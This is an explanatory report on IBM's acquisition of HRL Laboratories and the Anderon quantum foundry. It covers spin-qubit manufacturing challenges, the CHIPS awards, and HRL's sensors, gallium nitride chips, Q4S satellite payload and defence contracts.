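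I-Connect007's *IBM Advances to Next Phase of DARPA Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* reports IBM's move to Stage B, which DARPA announced in November 2025. Gambetta called this a firm validation of IBM's approach. That slightly overstates it, because a company enters Stage B by presenting a plausible concept, and DARPA then examines the plan closely. IBM's entry is based on superconducting qubits. Finke reports that IBM is working in the programme with SEEQC, which makes fast superconducting logic circuits that use much less power than silicon electronics. He speculates that IBM could one day combine these circuits with HRL's spin qubits, which might ease the heat problem, though neither company has announced such a plan.

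DARPA did not publicly name HRL among the companies in either stage. Three other developers of silicon spin qubits, Diraq, Quantum Motion and Silicon Quantum Computing, reached Stage B. DARPA's reviewers therefore had not ruled out silicon, but they had not publicly assessed HRL's three-electron design.

Starling should be ready four years before DARPA's 2033 deadline, but its 200 logical qubits would be too few for some of the best-known applications. Breaking RSA-2048, for example, takes about 1,400 by the estimate PostQuantum cites. Blue Jay would have enough for that, but if it arrives in the mid-2030s, it will probably miss the deadline. IBM may then have to show DARPA that Starling, or a machine between the two, is worth more than it costs.

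## The foundry that may make the chips

In May 2026, two months before it agreed to buy HRL, IBM announced Anderon, a new company based in Albany, New York, that would make quantum chips for IBM and other developers. Anderon's first products are mainly for superconducting machines, but if IBM ever sells a spin-qubit computer, Anderon is the company most likely to make its processor.

### Why IBM wanted a foundry

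A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed. A pure-play foundry sells no chips of its own, so it does not compete with its customers. Taiwan's TSMC is the best-known example. Customers design their chips using a process design kit, a set of files that describes the shapes and materials the factory can produce and how the finished parts will behave.

Futurum Group's *Will a U.S. Quantum Foundry Leverage $4.6 Billion in New Capital* (2026) explains that until 2024 a "quantum foundry" usually meant a university laboratory that could make a few wafers. Companies now expect larger volumes, design kits and consistent quality.

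IBM's own machines would not keep such a factory busy. Blue Jay needs about 48,000 physical qubits for its error-correcting code. At one square millimetre each, they would fit on a single 300-millimetre wafer, which has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Failed chips and the qubits for logical gates could multiply the area needed by ten or twenty, and IBM also uses wafers to try out designs. Even so, IBM would need very few wafers compared with the more than ten million that TSMC makes each year. A factory costs almost as much to run half empty as full, so outside customers would make each wafer cheaper.

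In 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, $1.5 billion to take over two IBM chip factories that were losing about $700 million a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM spins off America's first quantum chip foundry*. *US backs Anderon, GF quantum foundries as Intel targets QPUs with 18A* (Liang, 2026) describes a US government policy of pooling the quantum industry's scattered demand by subsidising shared factories and taking stakes in companies.

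Faster development is another motive. All of IBM's current processors come from 300-millimetre wafers made in Albany. Gambetta estimates that moving from 200-millimetre wafers sped up output roughly 30-fold, according to Tom's Hardware. That figure combines a tenfold increase in device complexity with a threefold increase in the number of devices IBM makes.

IBM calls Anderon the world's first pure-play quantum foundry, which is true only if "pure-play" excludes factories that also make ordinary chips. SkyWater, a Minnesota contract chipmaker, already makes chips for D-Wave and PsiQuantum. Its chief executive expected the company to have seven quantum customers in 2025, about twice as many as before, according to Oxbow Industries' *SkyWater CEO Calls Company Quantum Foundry* (2025).

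### The award and the government's stake

When IBM (2026) announced Anderon on 21 May, it had only a letter of intent from the US Department of Commerce. The letter proposed $1 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip research and production. IBM promised another $1 billion in cash, along with patents, equipment and staff, and said it expected more investors.

The final agreement followed on 16 September. Nordqvist (2026), in *IBM-backed Anderon finalizes up to $1B US quantum foundry award*, points out that IBM (2026) gives the award as $1 billion, while Commerce describes it as "up to" that amount. The money is for research and development, so it doesn't guarantee that Anderon will be profitable. Proposed CHIPS awards can shrink before they become final. Samsung's fell from $6.4 billion to $4.75 billion, but Anderon's kept its original ceiling.

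The award was the largest of nine that Commerce proposed on the same day, and it made up almost exactly half of their $2.013 billion total. The table is based on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026).

| Company | Proposed award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | $1 billion | Foundry for superconducting wafers |
| GlobalFoundries | $375 million | Foundry for five kinds of qubit, including silicon spin |
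| Atom Computing | $100 million | Control of tens of thousands of neutral atoms |
| D-Wave | $100 million | Better superconducting annealers and gate-based processors |
| Infleqtion | $100 million | Lasers, readout and error correction for neutral atoms |
| PsiQuantum | $100 million | Materials, detectors and packaging for photonic qubits |
| Quantinuum | $100 million | Optical parts for trapped-ion machines |
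| Rigetti | Up to $100 million | Readout electronics and refrigerators for superconducting qubits |
| Diraq | Up to $38 million | Larger and more reliable arrays of silicon spin qubits |

Commerce said it would receive a minority, non-controlling stake "in each company" in return. This probably means all nine companies. Tom's Hardware takes it to mean only the seven that are not building foundries, but also reports that GlobalFoundries, one of the other two, disclosed a federal stake of 1%. Rigetti disclosed that the government would buy its common stock at a 15% discount, so $100 million would buy shares worth about $118 million.

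IBM gave no such terms for Anderon in May or September. It did not say how large the government's stake is, or whether the stake is in IBM or only in Anderon, which seems more likely because Anderon receives the award. If the government bought shares in Anderon at the same price as IBM, its fraction would be

1 / (2 + *V*)

where *V* is the value, in billions of dollars, of the patents, equipment and staff that IBM contributes. The government would own a third of Anderon if these were worth $1 billion and a fifth if they were worth $3 billion. The real stake could be much smaller, because Commerce may treat most of the award as a grant.

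Optics & Photonics News' *US Commerce Department Announces US$2 Billion in CHIPS Quantum Awards* compares the stakes to the government's 2025 conversion of Intel's CHIPS grants into shares and the Pentagon's investment in the mining company MP Materials. The Intel conversion gave the government about 10% of the company. A non-controlling government stake in Anderon would leave IBM in charge unless the other expected investors bought a large share.

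### IBM's $10 billion pledge

On 2 June, twelve days after the letter of intent, IBM (2026) pledged to invest more than $10 billion in quantum computing over five years. The investment covers research, equipment, manufacturing, partnerships and acquisitions. IBM also disclosed the plan in a filing with the US securities regulator, according to Constellation Research's *IBM to invest $10 billion in quantum over 5 years*.

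IBM agreed to buy HRL seven weeks later, and the purchase fits the last of those categories. At the likely price of $0.5 billion to just under $1 billion, it would use 5 to 10% of the pledge. IBM did not say whether its $1 billion for Anderon also counts toward the pledge. The June announcement lists Anderon among the existing IBM strengths that the new investment "builds on".

The pledge works out to about $2 billion a year, just over a fifth of IBM's current total spending on research and development. IBM did not disclose how much it was already spending on quantum computing, so the increase could be large or small. The total pledge is about nine times the $1.1 billion in quantum contracts that IBM has signed since 2017.

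The five years from June 2026 end in mid-2031, after Starling's planned date by two years but before Blue Jay's. Most of the money is therefore likely to go to superconducting machines, and IBM's plan for spin qubits gives it little reason to pay for a full production line before mid-2031.

### What Anderon can make now

By mid-September the first quantum wafers were going through production at Anderon's factory. This was a modest milestone, since the wafers were not yet finished and IBM was already making its processors on wafers of the same size in the same city. Nordqvist notes that Anderon had not disclosed any customers, a date for commercial production, or its yield (the share of chips that work).

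Anderon offers wafers for arrays of superconducting qubits, the wiring that carries signals in and out, and parts of the readout system. Its processes include making superconducting wires, bumps that join one chip to another, and through-silicon vias, which are metal connections through the wafer. IBM says Anderon will expand to other kinds of qubit but has given no date.

When IBM agreed to buy HRL, it said the purchase could bring HRL and Anderon closer together, "including potential plans to develop spin qubit manufacturing". It announced no budget or schedule for those plans. Three weeks after the purchase closed, IBM announced Anderon's final award without mentioning HRL or spin qubits.

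Commerce described IBM's award as money for superconducting wafers, so IBM may have to pay for a spin-qubit line itself. GlobalFoundries has federal money for such a line. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026) puts the company's final award at up to $375 million. The award also covers design kits for transistor circuits that work at very low temperatures. HRL's cold controller is one such circuit.

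Anderon could help HRL sooner with parts that contain no qubits. HRL needs superconducting wiring and reliable chip-to-chip connections, which are close to what Anderon already makes. HRL's ribbon cable is a less obvious candidate, because processing its plastic insulation would probably require equipment that Anderon does not use for rigid wafers.

### Moving HRL's process to larger wafers

A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of the 200-millimetre wafers that HRL uses, so it holds more chips. The larger size matters more because the most advanced lithography equipment accepts nothing smaller. To switch, HRL would have to replace almost every tool and then find new settings for each manufacturing step.

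The silicon and silicon-germanium layers are probably the hardest part to reproduce. HRL's large valley splittings depend on the exact germanium profile of these layers. Gas flow and temperature differ from one reactor to another, so the same recipe can produce a different profile. Later steps must also stay cool enough to keep germanium from spreading into the silicon.

Anderon would need a reactor supplied with isotopically purified silicon and germanium gases. A 50-nanometre layer of silicon-germanium covering a 300-millimetre wafer weighs only about 11 milligrams, though a reactor uses much more gas than ends up in the layer. Sharing the reactor with work that uses gases with the natural mix of isotopes would risk leaving magnetic isotopes behind, so a dedicated machine would be safer.

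IBM could test the layers before moving anything else. It could use HRL's resistance measurements to estimate valley splitting without a complete qubit chip. It could also grow layers on 300-millimetre wafers, cut them down to 200 millimetres and finish them with HRL's existing tools. If the qubits then performed worse, the new layers would be the likely cause.

Published work shows that factories can grow such layers on large wafers. *Industrial 300mm wafer processed spin qubits in natural silicon/silicon-germanium* (Thomas Koch and colleagues, 2024) describes qubits made entirely on a 300-millimetre line, including the growth of the layers. Their one-qubit gates were more than 99% accurate. The qubits used natural silicon, but Intel has made 300-millimetre chips with purified silicon. Neither result shows that a factory can match HRL's valley splittings, and purifying the germanium as well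 is a further step.

### From electron beam to light

HRL draws its finest electrodes with an electron beam, which is fast enough for 18 qubits but slow for a million. The writing time is the electric charge needed to expose the wafer's sensitive coating, divided by the beam's current. If the coating needs 500 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the beam carries one nanoampere, and electrodes cover half of each qubit's ten square micrometres, one layer of one chip would take about half a second for 18 qubits and about seven hours for a million. An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner can expose more than 100 whole wafers in an hour.

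Older optical machines just miss the required resolution. The smallest distance at which a pattern can repeat in a single exposure is

λ / (2 NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. The best machines that use deep-ultraviolet light have λ = 193 nanometres and NA = 1.35, which gives 71.5 nanometres. HRL's electrodes repeat every 70. Standard EUV machines have λ = 13.5 nanometres and NA = 0.33, for a limit of about 20 nanometres, so they have plenty of room.

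IBM could also use two deep-ultraviolet exposures, each printing every second electrode. But any misalignment between the exposures would make the gaps between electrodes alternately wider and narrower, and the exchange interaction is very sensitive to such differences. Spacing the electrodes further apart would avoid this problem but make the dots larger. The energy that separates singlet and triplet pairs during readout falls roughly with the square of a dot's size, so increasing the spacing from 70 to 80 nanometres would lower it by about a quarter, leaving less protection against wrong readings.

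EUV is therefore the better match, and Albany has experience with it. In 2023, New York State committed $1 billion towards a centre at the Albany NanoTech Complex for High-NA EUV, the most advanced version. IBM has not said whether Anderon can use the centre's equipment. Superconducting chips do not need such fine patterns, so Anderon has little reason to buy its own machine for its present products.

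The change would make experiments less flexible. HRL can alter an electron-beam pattern by editing a file, but an optical machine needs a new mask, a patterned plate that is expensive and slow to make. IBM hopes manufacturing at Anderon will allow "faster learning cycles". That is likely once the design is stable enough to put many variations on one mask and test hundreds of chips. Until then, HRL may learn faster with its electron beam.

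### Contamination, yield and time

Chip factories restrict which materials can enter each machine because traces of some metals can ruin the next customer's transistors. HRL's chip contains niobium and indium, which many transistor factories would keep away from their main production lines. Anderon has an advantage because superconducting chips contain similar metals.

The first steps of HRL's process need very clean machines, because stray atoms near the dots can trap charge and create electrical noise. Wafers would have to receive their niobium and indium later, on other machines, and could not then return to the clean ones. These rules would be harder to follow if Anderon shared equipment with other companies at Albany NanoTech, whose tenants include Samsung and Applied Materials.

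Intel has the best evidence that a factory can overcome these problems for HRL's type of qubit. In 2023 it reported a 95% yield for Tunnel Falls, the 12-dot chip that has since run four exchange-only qubits. If dots fail independently, the same failure rate per dot would leave about 79% of 54-dot chips fully functional. On a chip with a million exchange-only qubits, about 1.3% would contain a bad dot, few enough for an error-correcting code to work around.

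These estimates are optimistic for HRL's design. Intel's dots form a single row that the wiring can reach from the sides, but HRL's three rails need several levels of wiring above the dots. A dot that holds an electron may also be too noisy for accurate gates. Intel reached high yields partly by testing whole wafers cold. IBM has described wafer testing at Anderon but has not said whether it includes cold tests.

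Intel announced a 300-millimetre process for spin qubits in 2018, five years before it released Tunnel Falls. HRL might need less time because it already has a working design, or more because its chip is more complicated. Either way, IBM doesn't expect to need spin qubits until after Blue Jay, so it can move the process one step at a time.

### Would IBM's competitors use Anderon?

TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, promised never to compete with the companies whose chips he made. Tom's Hardware argues that IBM cannot credibly promise the same, because it has deployed more than 90 quantum computers of its own. Gambetta's comments when Anderon received its award also show that IBM puts its own needs first. He said Anderon gives IBM's roadmap the manufacturing base it requires.

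A foundry sees its customers' layouts, the materials they ask for, which changes improve the results, and how many chips they order. This information is especially sensitive in quantum computing, where a small change in material can make a qubit last much longer. Customers may also worry that the foundry would process IBM's wafers first when its machines are busy.

NAND Research's *IBM Anderon Announcement* rules out several large competitors as Anderon customers for technical reasons. Trapped-ion companies such as IonQ and Quantinuum do not use superconducting wafers, and Microsoft's qubits need a different process. Google uses superconducting qubits but has its own factory. That leaves smaller superconducting companies, and Tom's Hardware names Rigetti, IQM and SEEQC. All three already make their own chips, so Anderon would have to offer something clearly better or cheaper.

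IBM has taken some steps towards separating the two businesses. Anderon is a standalone company with its own chief executive, Mukesh Khare, and outside investors could eventually reduce IBM's influence. But IBM's announcements about Anderon described no specific safeguards, such as separate computer systems, a ban on sharing customers' data with IBM's quantum team, guaranteed production capacity or independent audits. Private contracts may contain them. SkyWater's *I Spent a Decade Waiting on Quantum Wafers*, by contrast, advertises protection of customers' designs as a main reason to choose the company's factory. But SkyWater has a similar conflict of interest, because IonQ agreed in January 2026 to buy it.

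Customers sometimes accept such conflicts. Samsung made the processors for Apple's iPhones for years while selling competing phones, because few other factories could do the work. Apple later moved its orders to TSMC. A small company developing superconducting qubits might accept a similar arrangement with Anderon if it had no other access to 300-millimetre production.

Developers of silicon spin qubits have less reason to accept it. Before IBM bought HRL, a company such as Diraq could see IBM as a distant competitor with a different technology, but IBM now owns a direct rival. These developers also have other manufacturers to choose from. Diraq already works with imec, and GlobalFoundries, which does not sell quantum computers, has federal money to make silicon spin qubits. If the developers stay away, HRL will be Anderon's only important customer for spin qubits, and IBM will have to pay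 for most of the production line.

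## Sensors, materials and government work that came with HRL

HRL also makes navigation sensors, radio chips, infrared detectors and satellite hardware, some of which are closer to market than its qubits. The Quantum Insider's *IBM Completes Acquisition of HRL Laboratories* reproduces IBM's list of what it bought, which includes quantum sensing, advanced communications and materials science.

### A rubidium source for portable atomic clocks

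An atomic clock tunes a microwave signal to the frequency at which atoms switch between two energy levels, then counts the signal's cycles. The longer the clock observes each atom, the more precisely it can find that frequency. Rubidium atoms move at about 300 metres per second at room temperature but only 17 centimetres per second at 100 microkelvin, so clocks with laser-cooled atoms are much more accurate.

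Cold-atom clocks are hard to make portable, partly because of their rubidium sources. Conventional sources release rubidium by heating, often use several watts and can't reabsorb it. HRL Laboratories' *HRL Researchers Develop a Low-Power Cold-Atom Source for Atomic Clocks* (2017) explains that the leftover warm atoms add noise.

HRL's alternative works like a rechargeable battery. A voltage drives rubidium ions out of a graphite reservoir and through a ceramic to the surface, where they pick up electrons and evaporate as atoms. Reversing the voltage pulls atoms back in. In *A Low-Power Reversible Alkali Atom Source*, Kang, Mott and colleagues used 5 volts to double or halve the rubidium vapour density in 10 to 15 seconds.

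HRL and NIST then used the source to fill a trap that uses six laser beams and a magnetic field to hold cold atoms. In *A magneto-optic trap using a reversible, solid-state alkali-metal source*, Kang, Moore and colleagues (2019) collected 5 million atoms, and the trap filled with a time constant of about one second. When they switched the voltage off, the cloud shrank with a time constant of about 100 seconds. Reversing the voltage cut this to about one second. The device used about 100 milliwatts, mostly to stay at 100 °C.

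In this experiment, the team tested one component on a laboratory bench and did not measure how well a clock would keep time with it. HRL Laboratories' *SAVER Project to Build on Earlier Cold-Atom Success* (2019) describes a more ambitious goal, an atom source fast enough for clouds at about a nanokelvin. HRL hoped this could shrink a navigation system from the size of several kitchen tables to that of a laptop bag.

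### Navigation, defence and medicine

In June, HRL Laboratories (2026) launched the AXI-R100, an inertial measurement unit for navigation. It tracks movement without satellite signals by measuring rotation and acceleration. It is not a quantum device. Its gyroscopes contain tiny vibrating silicon structures. When the unit turns, the Coriolis effect pushes the vibration sideways, and the electronics calculate the rate of turn from that sideways motion.

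According to HRL Laboratories' *AXI-R100 IMU* (2026), the unit weighs 900 grams, and its gyroscopes' constant error changes by about 0.1 degrees per hour from one start to the next. Uncorrected, an error of that size would put a drone flying at 50 metres per second about 160 metres off course after an hour. The accelerometers are a bigger limitation. The more precise version can have an error of 0.24 thousandths of the Earth's gravity, which adds up to about 420 metres in ten minutes. The version for violent manoeuvres can have an error of 4 thousandths, which adds up to 7 kilometres in the same time. These are pre-production specifications, and HRL expects to start production in 2027.

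IBM expects HRL's quantum sensors to find uses in the life sciences, navigation and defence. HRL's atom source is a step towards quantum sensors for navigation, but such sensors are difficult to use in moving vehicles. DARPA started its Robust Quantum Sensors programme because vibration and electromagnetic interference degrade the sensors' performance, and shielding is too bulky for widespread use.

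HRL's own work gives less support to the medical expectation. SRI's *Quantum magnetic field sensing* describes sensors that picked up magnetic signals from the heart and brain without a shielded room or cryogenic cooling. The results show that quantum sensors can be medically useful, but SRI developed the sensors with Twinleaf and Princeton University, not with HRL. IBM's announcements of the purchase don't mention any HRL device for medical use.

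### Radio chips, infrared detectors and light materials

HRL's gallium nitride chips amplify very high-frequency radio signals, including those around 94 gigahertz. Signals at that frequency pass through fog and dust better than visible light does, and they suit compact radars. In each transistor, a gate 40 nanometres long controls a thin sheet of electrons. The short gate makes the transistor fast. Gallium nitride withstands about ten times the electric field that silicon does, so the transistor can also deliver a lot of power.

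MACOM, a US chipmaker that plans to put HRL's process into production, reports that the transistors deliver more than 2 watts per millimetre of width at frequencies up to 94 gigahertz. It says their power-added efficiency (the share of supplied electrical power that becomes additional radio power) reaches 70% at 30 gigahertz and 40% at 94 gigahertz. Compound Semiconductor's *HRL’s GaN from innovation to qualification* also reports the 70% figure and describes accelerated tests of the transistors' lifetime.

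HRL's products for the higher frequencies have lower efficiencies than MACOM's best figures. The amplifier in HRL Laboratories' *Preliminary Datasheet P-G94-PA-T3L* (2026) delivers 27 dBm (half a watt) and draws 0.315 amperes at 12 volts (3.8 watts), so its efficiency is about 13%. HRL Laboratories' *P BAL WPA T3L Datasheet* (2026) lists 8% for a chip that covers a wider band, from 80 to 100 gigahertz. Some loss is normal because a complete amplifier has to combine the output of several transistors and work across a range of frequencies.

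HRL makes infrared detectors in Camarillo that absorb photons with enough energy to free an electron in the semiconductor. A material that needs 0.25 electronvolts, for example, detects wavelengths up to about 5 micrometres. HRL has also worked on curved detectors, which allow smaller cameras. A simple lens focuses a scene onto a curved surface, so a flat detector needs extra lenses to keep the edges sharp. IBM Research says HRL's curved detectors produce better images but gives no measurements.

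In materials science, HRL is best known for the metallic microlattice it presented in 2011. The material is a mesh of hollow nickel tubes with a density of 0.9 milligrams per cubic centimetre, lower than that of air. Fifteen years later, IBM Research still lists shock absorbers and energy storage as potential applications.

### Entanglement swapping on Boeing's Q4S satellite

HRL is Boeing's payload partner for Q4S, a satellite meant to test entanglement swapping in space. Swapping entangles two particles that have never met. Suppose one source produces photons A and B in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and another produces C and D in the same state, where 0 and 1 could stand for horizontal and vertical polarisation. In the order ABCD, the four photons are in the state

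½(|0000⟩ + |0011⟩ + |1100⟩ + |1111⟩)

A joint measurement of B and C determines how they are related without revealing either one's value. If it finds them in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, only the first and last terms survive, which leaves A and D in that state too. The measurement has four possible results, all equally likely, and each leaves A and D entangled in a known way. Standard optical equipment can identify only two of them, so at least half of attempts fail.

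HRL Laboratories built a 15-kilogram assembly with two photon-pair sources, which Boeing planned to keep on the ground as a twin of the one in orbit. Each source produced more than 2,500 detected pairs per second, with a fidelity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means a perfect match to the intended state. These figures describe the sources, not the swap. If the errors are random and the joint measurement is perfect, two sources of fidelity *F* give a swapped pair of fidelity

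*F*² + (1 − *F*)²/3

This is 0.65 for *F* = 0.8 and 0.81 for *F* = 0.9. Both values are above 0.5, the level that proves entanglement.

Swaps are much rarer than pairs because both sources have to produce a pair at the same moment. *High-rate Scalable Entanglement Swapping Between Remote Entanglement Sources* (2026) reports just over 200 good swaps per second in a local test, from sources with 1.3 and 1.7 million detected pairs per second. HRL's sources would produce well under one swap per second if lasers pulsed them tens of millions of times per second, which is a common rate. That could be enough for a year-long demonstration but not for a useful network.

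Boeing (2026) announced in June that the flight hardware had achieved high-fidelity entanglement swapping on the ground and passed its environmental tests. Boeing then delivered the hardware for installation in the satellite. It did not publish the fidelity or the swap rate but plans to submit the results for peer review. Chomsky notes in *Boeing advances Q4S quantum networking satellite after entanglement-swapping ground tests* that Boeing's claim of leading performance rests on its own comparison with published experiments.

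Boeing is paying for the Q4S mission, which it originally planned to launch in 2026 (Boeing, 2024). The launch is now due in 2027. Both photon sources and the detectors are on board, so Q4S will test whether entanglement swapping works in orbit but will not connect two distant places.

### What entanglement could do for IBM's computers

Entanglement links let two quantum computers work as one. If each computer holds half of an entangled pair, they can use it, along with ordinary messages, to perform a CNOT between a qubit in one and a qubit in the other. Each CNOT uses up a pair, so at 200 pairs per second, a million of them would take 83 minutes, even without error correction.

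Good pairs are hard to supply over long distances because optical fibre loses photons. About 1 in 100 photons survives 100 kilometres of good fibre, and about 1 in 10²⁰ survives 1,000 kilometres. Swapping helps because stations along the route can create entanglement over short stretches and then join them, provided they can store the photons' states while they wait. In empty space a beam mainly spreads out, so the loss grows only with the square of the distance. Satellites are probably essential for a global network, according to a review that Boeing (2026) cites and Boeing researchers helped write.

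IBM already works with Cisco on quantum networking, according to GovCon Wire's *IBM to Buy HRL Laboratories in Quantum Expansion Push*. HRL's experience with photon sources could help, but Q4S doesn't include the step IBM needs most, connecting a photon to a qubit in a computer. IBM's superconducting qubits exchange microwave photons, which thermal noise would swamp in a cable at room temperature. Photons in optical fibre have nearly 40,000 times as much energy, so IBM needs a device that converts between the two without destroying the quantum state.

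HRL has studied the equivalent problem for its own qubits. HRL Laboratories' *Qubit Systems Laboratory* lists a 2020 paper on transferring information between three-electron qubits and photons, and a 2023 conference talk titled "Towards an Exchange-Only Compatible Spin-Photon Interface". The title suggests that HRL did not yet have a finished interface in 2023. Spin qubits usually couple to microwave photons, so a link between buildings would still need the conversion to light. IBM can connect superconducting chips inside one refrigerator with its l-couplers, without using light.

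### Government contracts

The US government has paid for much of this work, especially through DARPA. The atom source came from a DARPA programme on cold-atom devices, with a contract that HRL's researchers also credit to a Navy research centre. The values of some smaller awards are public:

| DARPA award to HRL | Value |
|---|---|
| Gyroscope tied to an atomic frequency reference, 2016 | $4.3 million |
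| Low-power crystal oscillator for atomic clocks | $1.5 million |
| Battery-powered atomic clock, first phase | $775,159, with a possible $697,826 to follow |

The first two values come from HRL Laboratories' *HRL to receive $4.3 million DARPA Award* (2016) and HRL's page on atomic clocks, and the third from ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Partners With 4 Firms to Develop Battery-Powered Atomic Clocks*. The three values total at most $7.3 million and are a poor guide to HRL's current government income.

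Defence money also paid for much of the gallium nitride work. *Progress Towards a 40nm GaN Foundry*, by Herrault, Corrion and colleagues, traces HRL's technology to a DARPA programme called NEXT and describes another that prepared it for production. MACOM also lists another DARPA programme, a programme run by the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense, and HRL's own funds as sources of funding.

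The sale probably did not interrupt these contracts. US procurement rules normally don't require the government to approve a contract transfer when a buyer acquires a contractor's shares and the contractor survives as a legal entity. HRL remains a separate subsidiary, so it is still the contracting party.

### Security and export rules

A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and it must report a change of owner so that the Defense Department can check for foreign control. The new parent must normally hold a clearance at the same level or formally agree to stay out of the classified work. The check is simpler because IBM is American, but owning HRL does not by itself give IBM's staff access to HRL's classified projects.

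Export rules also apply to unclassified technology. HRL's data sheets state that its amplifiers and navigation unit fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces. Whether a licence is needed depends on the product, the destination and the user. Honeywell Aerospace's *HG9900 Inertial Measurement Unit* says that the HG9900, a more established navigation unit, generally requires a licence. Military and some space products can fall under the State Department's stricter arms rules, which require a registered company to report a change of ownership within five days.

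These rules could complicate cooperation within IBM. Sending controlled designs from Malibu to IBM's laboratory in Zurich counts as an export, and showing them to a foreign employee in California can count as one too. In September 2024 the Commerce Department extended its controls to silicon chips designed to work at or below 4.5 kelvin and to layers of highly purified silicon and germanium. HRL's cold controller works at 4 kelvin, and its qubit chips use such layers, so IBM may need licences or exemptions to share either the controller or the chips with its researchers abroad.

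### What IBM will keep, and the work with Boeing and GM

IBM has said it wants to "industrialize" quantum sensing and expects HRL's wider portfolio to help it develop communications and "mission-critical systems". HRL said it would continue to develop technologies under its new owner. Neither company has promised to keep any particular product line, and IBM has published no budget for the work outside quantum computing.

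The first known change is to qubit fabrication. GovCon Wire's *IBM Closes HRL Laboratories Purchase* reports that Gambetta told Reuters in July that HRL's chip fabrication would move from California to IBM's New York facility in the near term. HRL now says on its Qubit Systems Laboratory page that it is "aggressively transitioning much of our quantum dot fabrication to Anderon", so the move has gone further than IBM's announcements about Anderon suggested. HRL's statement covers only quantum dots and does not imply that the gallium nitride or infrared work will leave California. But if that work shares clean rooms or equipment with the qubit team, it may have to bear more of the shared costs.

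IBM has not said which projects it will continue with Boeing and GM. Q4S is the obvious candidate with Boeing, since HRL helped build the payload and its engineers could help interpret the data after launch, but IBM did not mention the satellite when it announced or completed the purchase. No project with GM is as clear a candidate. HRL designed the AXI-R100 for production in automotive volumes and suggests it for cars with higher levels of autonomy, but neither HRL nor IBM has named GM as a customer.
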